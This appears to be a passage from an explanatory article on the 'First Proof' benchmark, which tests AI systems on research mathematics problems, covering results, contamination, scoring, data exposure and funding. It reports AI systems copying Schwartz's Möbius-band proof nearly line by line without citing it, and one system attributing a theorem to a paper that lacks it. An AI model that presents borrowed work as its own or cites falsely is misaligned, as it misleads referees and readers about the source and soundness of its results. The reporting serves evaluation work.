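The time people had needed to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. Two systems gave essentially flawless proofs for problem 6, which had taken two mathematicians months, while no system made substantial progress on problem 4. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Williams suggests that the problems the systems did not solve were further from anything in the literature. This does not fit problem 10 very well. Two systems found a workable approach to it but did not prove the technical lemmas, even though its contributors had described their proof as an analogue of a published argument about groups.

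One of the seven passes was for a partial answer. Problem 3 concerns a weighted average of random variables that each equal 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and asks for which *p* the average is at least *p* with probability at least *p*. With three equal weights and *p* = 0.4, the average reaches 0.4 only if at least two of the variables equal 1, which happens with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. This is less than 0.4, so the statement fails for *p* = 0.4. The contributors had proved it only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, although they suspected it might hold up to 1/3. ProofCouncil proved it for *p* = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for a second family of fractions that seems to be new. The referees accepted this as correct and original work. But neither ProofCouncil nor the contributors had answered the whole question, so by including it the organisers had relaxed their rule that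 somebody must already have solved each problem.

Each system ran only once, so errors on OpenAI's servers left ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6. Abouzaid and colleagues think it would plausibly have passed, because the model it was built on did. Timeouts also spoiled parts of the Princeton run, so that system's single pass probably understates what it could do. The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone, at about 40 times the cost ($4,799 against $117).

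### Uncredited borrowing in problem 2

Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz of Brown University, who had recently solved an old puzzle about how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band. Such a band is a strip with a half twist and its ends taped together. Schwartz proved that, for the band to be smooth, the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide.

For First Proof, Schwartz changed the material. The strip now consists of triangles, each of which must change shape so that its edge on the strip's border gets shorter and the two edges that cross the strip get longer. The task was to prove that √3 is still the limit. Schwartz's theorem covers only paper that does not stretch, so a system could not simply quote it. He wrote beforehand that an AI system would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant, understand it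 and adapt it to the new setting. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his.

Three systems adapted Schwartz's proof. Its central step is to find two straight lines across the strip that end up at right angles in the same plane, like the strokes of a T, and then compare lengths. ProofCouncil followed the paper line by line in places, with the same terms ("T-patterns", "bends") and point labels, but did not cite it. The UCLA harness also reused the labels, and its bibliography listed two much older works on the subject but not Schwartz's. One referee, presumably Schwartz, called this "pretty shocking". ChatGPT cited the paper only as background to the second half of its proof, although the first half followed it closely. The Princeton system openly used Schwartz's theorem but treated it as if it already covered the new problem. The referees rejected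 that proof because it assumed what it had to prove.

The other three passed with minor revisions, because under the rules a correct proof could not fail for bad citations. Abouzaid and colleagues say a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's version immediately if a person had submitted it.

The paper could have been in the systems' training data, or they could have downloaded it during the test. Both count as contamination. But adapting the argument took real work, and ProofCouncil also built an example from six triangles that surprised the referees. The problem had passed the check for nearby proofs because the trial models had not managed the adaptation. A stronger model may be able to adapt a published proof that a weaker one cannot, so a check with one set of models cannot guarantee much about stronger ones.

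Citations were poor elsewhere as well. On problem 1 the referees suspected two systems of using another mathematician's technique without credit. On problem 4 ChatGPT attributed essentially the theorem it had been asked to prove to an earlier paper that does not contain it. A reader who trusted the citation would have concluded that the answer had leaked.

### The October round

The third round followed the same plan with longer proofs. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. Readers can therefore distinguish a proof copied without credit from one with a small repairable mistake. In June, both could be classed as "minor revisions".

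The organisers also introduced negative marks, to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that the correctness score ran from −1 to 1, that a proof counted as correct at 0.5 or above, and that a missing answer scored zero. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system that is right with probability *q* can expect *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 points from answering, so it should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. This addresses a complaint from February that specialists had spent hours on nonsensical answers presented with confidence.

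| System | Main models | Web search | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | On | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | On | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | On | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | Off | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | Off | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. First Proof says that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more than in June, though ProofCouncil's figure counts the lost problem 6 as solved. ProofCouncil's cost also fell from about $3,200 to $1,888, and the OpenAI model's from $117 to $36. MerLean was built partly on GPT-6 Astra but did worse than that model alone, so a harness does not always help.

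Only Siege, which Anthropic provided, used the option not to answer. It declined five problems and got three of the other five right. Its success rate was lower than that of GPT-6 Astra, which got seven out of ten right, but it left the referees with only two wrong proofs to read.

GPT-6 Astra had adequate citations in four of its ten solutions and ProofCouncil in seven. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got a negative average score for their writing, even though nearly all of them were correct.

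Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Every proof it submitted contained major errors, and the reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's leading model of December 2025. First Proof concludes that open-weight models lag further behind in research mathematics than on general AI benchmarks. This is plausible, but with one harness and one model, nobody can tell how much of the failure the harness caused. In the January 2027 round, the organisers will test open-weight and closed systems separately to find out how the open-weight ones fail.

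The three systems with web search took the top three places, perhaps because they found useful material online, but a later test suggests that a good harness can do very well on these problems without looking anything up. Jiang and colleagues at UCLA ran their own harness on the same problems with GPT-6 Astra and no web access, and report nine solved. The model came out before the problems did, so it could not have learned the published solutions in training. The comparison is loose, though, because the team lifted the time limit for two problems, and a language model graded the results by comparing final statements with the published answers, without reviewing the proofs.

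### Problems on company computers

Testing a closed model means sending the problems to the company that runs it. In June, three of the four systems used GPT-5.5 Pro, which had not been available with zero data retention in April. OpenAI could therefore have held the ten problems for nine to thirteen days before they became public.

This exposure probably did no harm, because OpenAI received the problems only as the systems were answering them, and the organisers did not plan to use the problems again. To cheat, someone at the company would have had to notice the queries and substitute a better answer while the test was running. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took about 40 minutes per problem on average, which would leave a human mathematician little time, although a company could in principle send the queries to a stronger model. The teams supplied their own access keys, so the queries were not anonymous.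 A leak during problem selection would be much more serious, and the organisers used zero data retention at that stage.

An open-weight model avoids the risk because a team can run it without sending anything to its developer. The Humanize team ran its own copy of Kimi K3. But a test restricted to open-weight models would have included only Humanize, which was the weakest entrant.

### Leaving out unreleased models

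The organisers accepted only AI models that the public could use, and harnesses whose code they could publish. They turned down offers to test companies' internal models, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. Williams reasoned that a public service for mathematicians should test tools that mathematicians can get. The rule also made the tests easier to reproduce, since anyone with enough money could run the same code.

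It kept out some of the strongest systems. Castelvecchi mentions Google's Aletheia, which had solved six of the February problems, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Kevin Barreto, the Cambridge mathematician who had been disappointed by the February results, said he would have enjoyed seeing internal models tested, to learn "where the actual frontier currently is". In February the companies' in-house systems had solved far more than the public ones, so the June headline that humans outperform AI was fair only for AI that people could buy at the time.

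### Money from the companies under test

The February round had no funding. For June, the organisers founded a non-profit, the First Proof Foundation, and asked for unrestricted donations from the companies whose systems they were considering. Anthropic and OpenAI donated, and Google.org (Google's charitable arm) and DARPA (the US military's research agency) had joined the funders by October. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI for Math Fund supported both later rounds.

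So OpenAI both donated and entered in both rounds. Anthropic donated in June but did not enter until October. Gilbert compares the worry about conflicts of interest to the one raised when drug companies sponsor researchers or even design the trials of their own drugs, though she adds that the group was working hard to avoid such conflicts.

The organisers' safeguards cover most of the ways donors' money could influence the challenge. In June they spent the companies' donations on creating problems and assessing solutions, and paid none of the money to the editors or the foundation's directors. They sought money from foundations to test non-commercial systems, and they publish their expenses. The strongest protection is probably the blind refereeing, because referees who don't know whose proof they are reading cannot favour a donor. It does not protect earlier decisions, such as which problems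 to keep and which systems to admit, which the editors make knowing who the donors are.

Contributors to the June round also promised not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026. The promise covered the whole round and more than three months after the results, but it left contributors free to work for AI companies from October.
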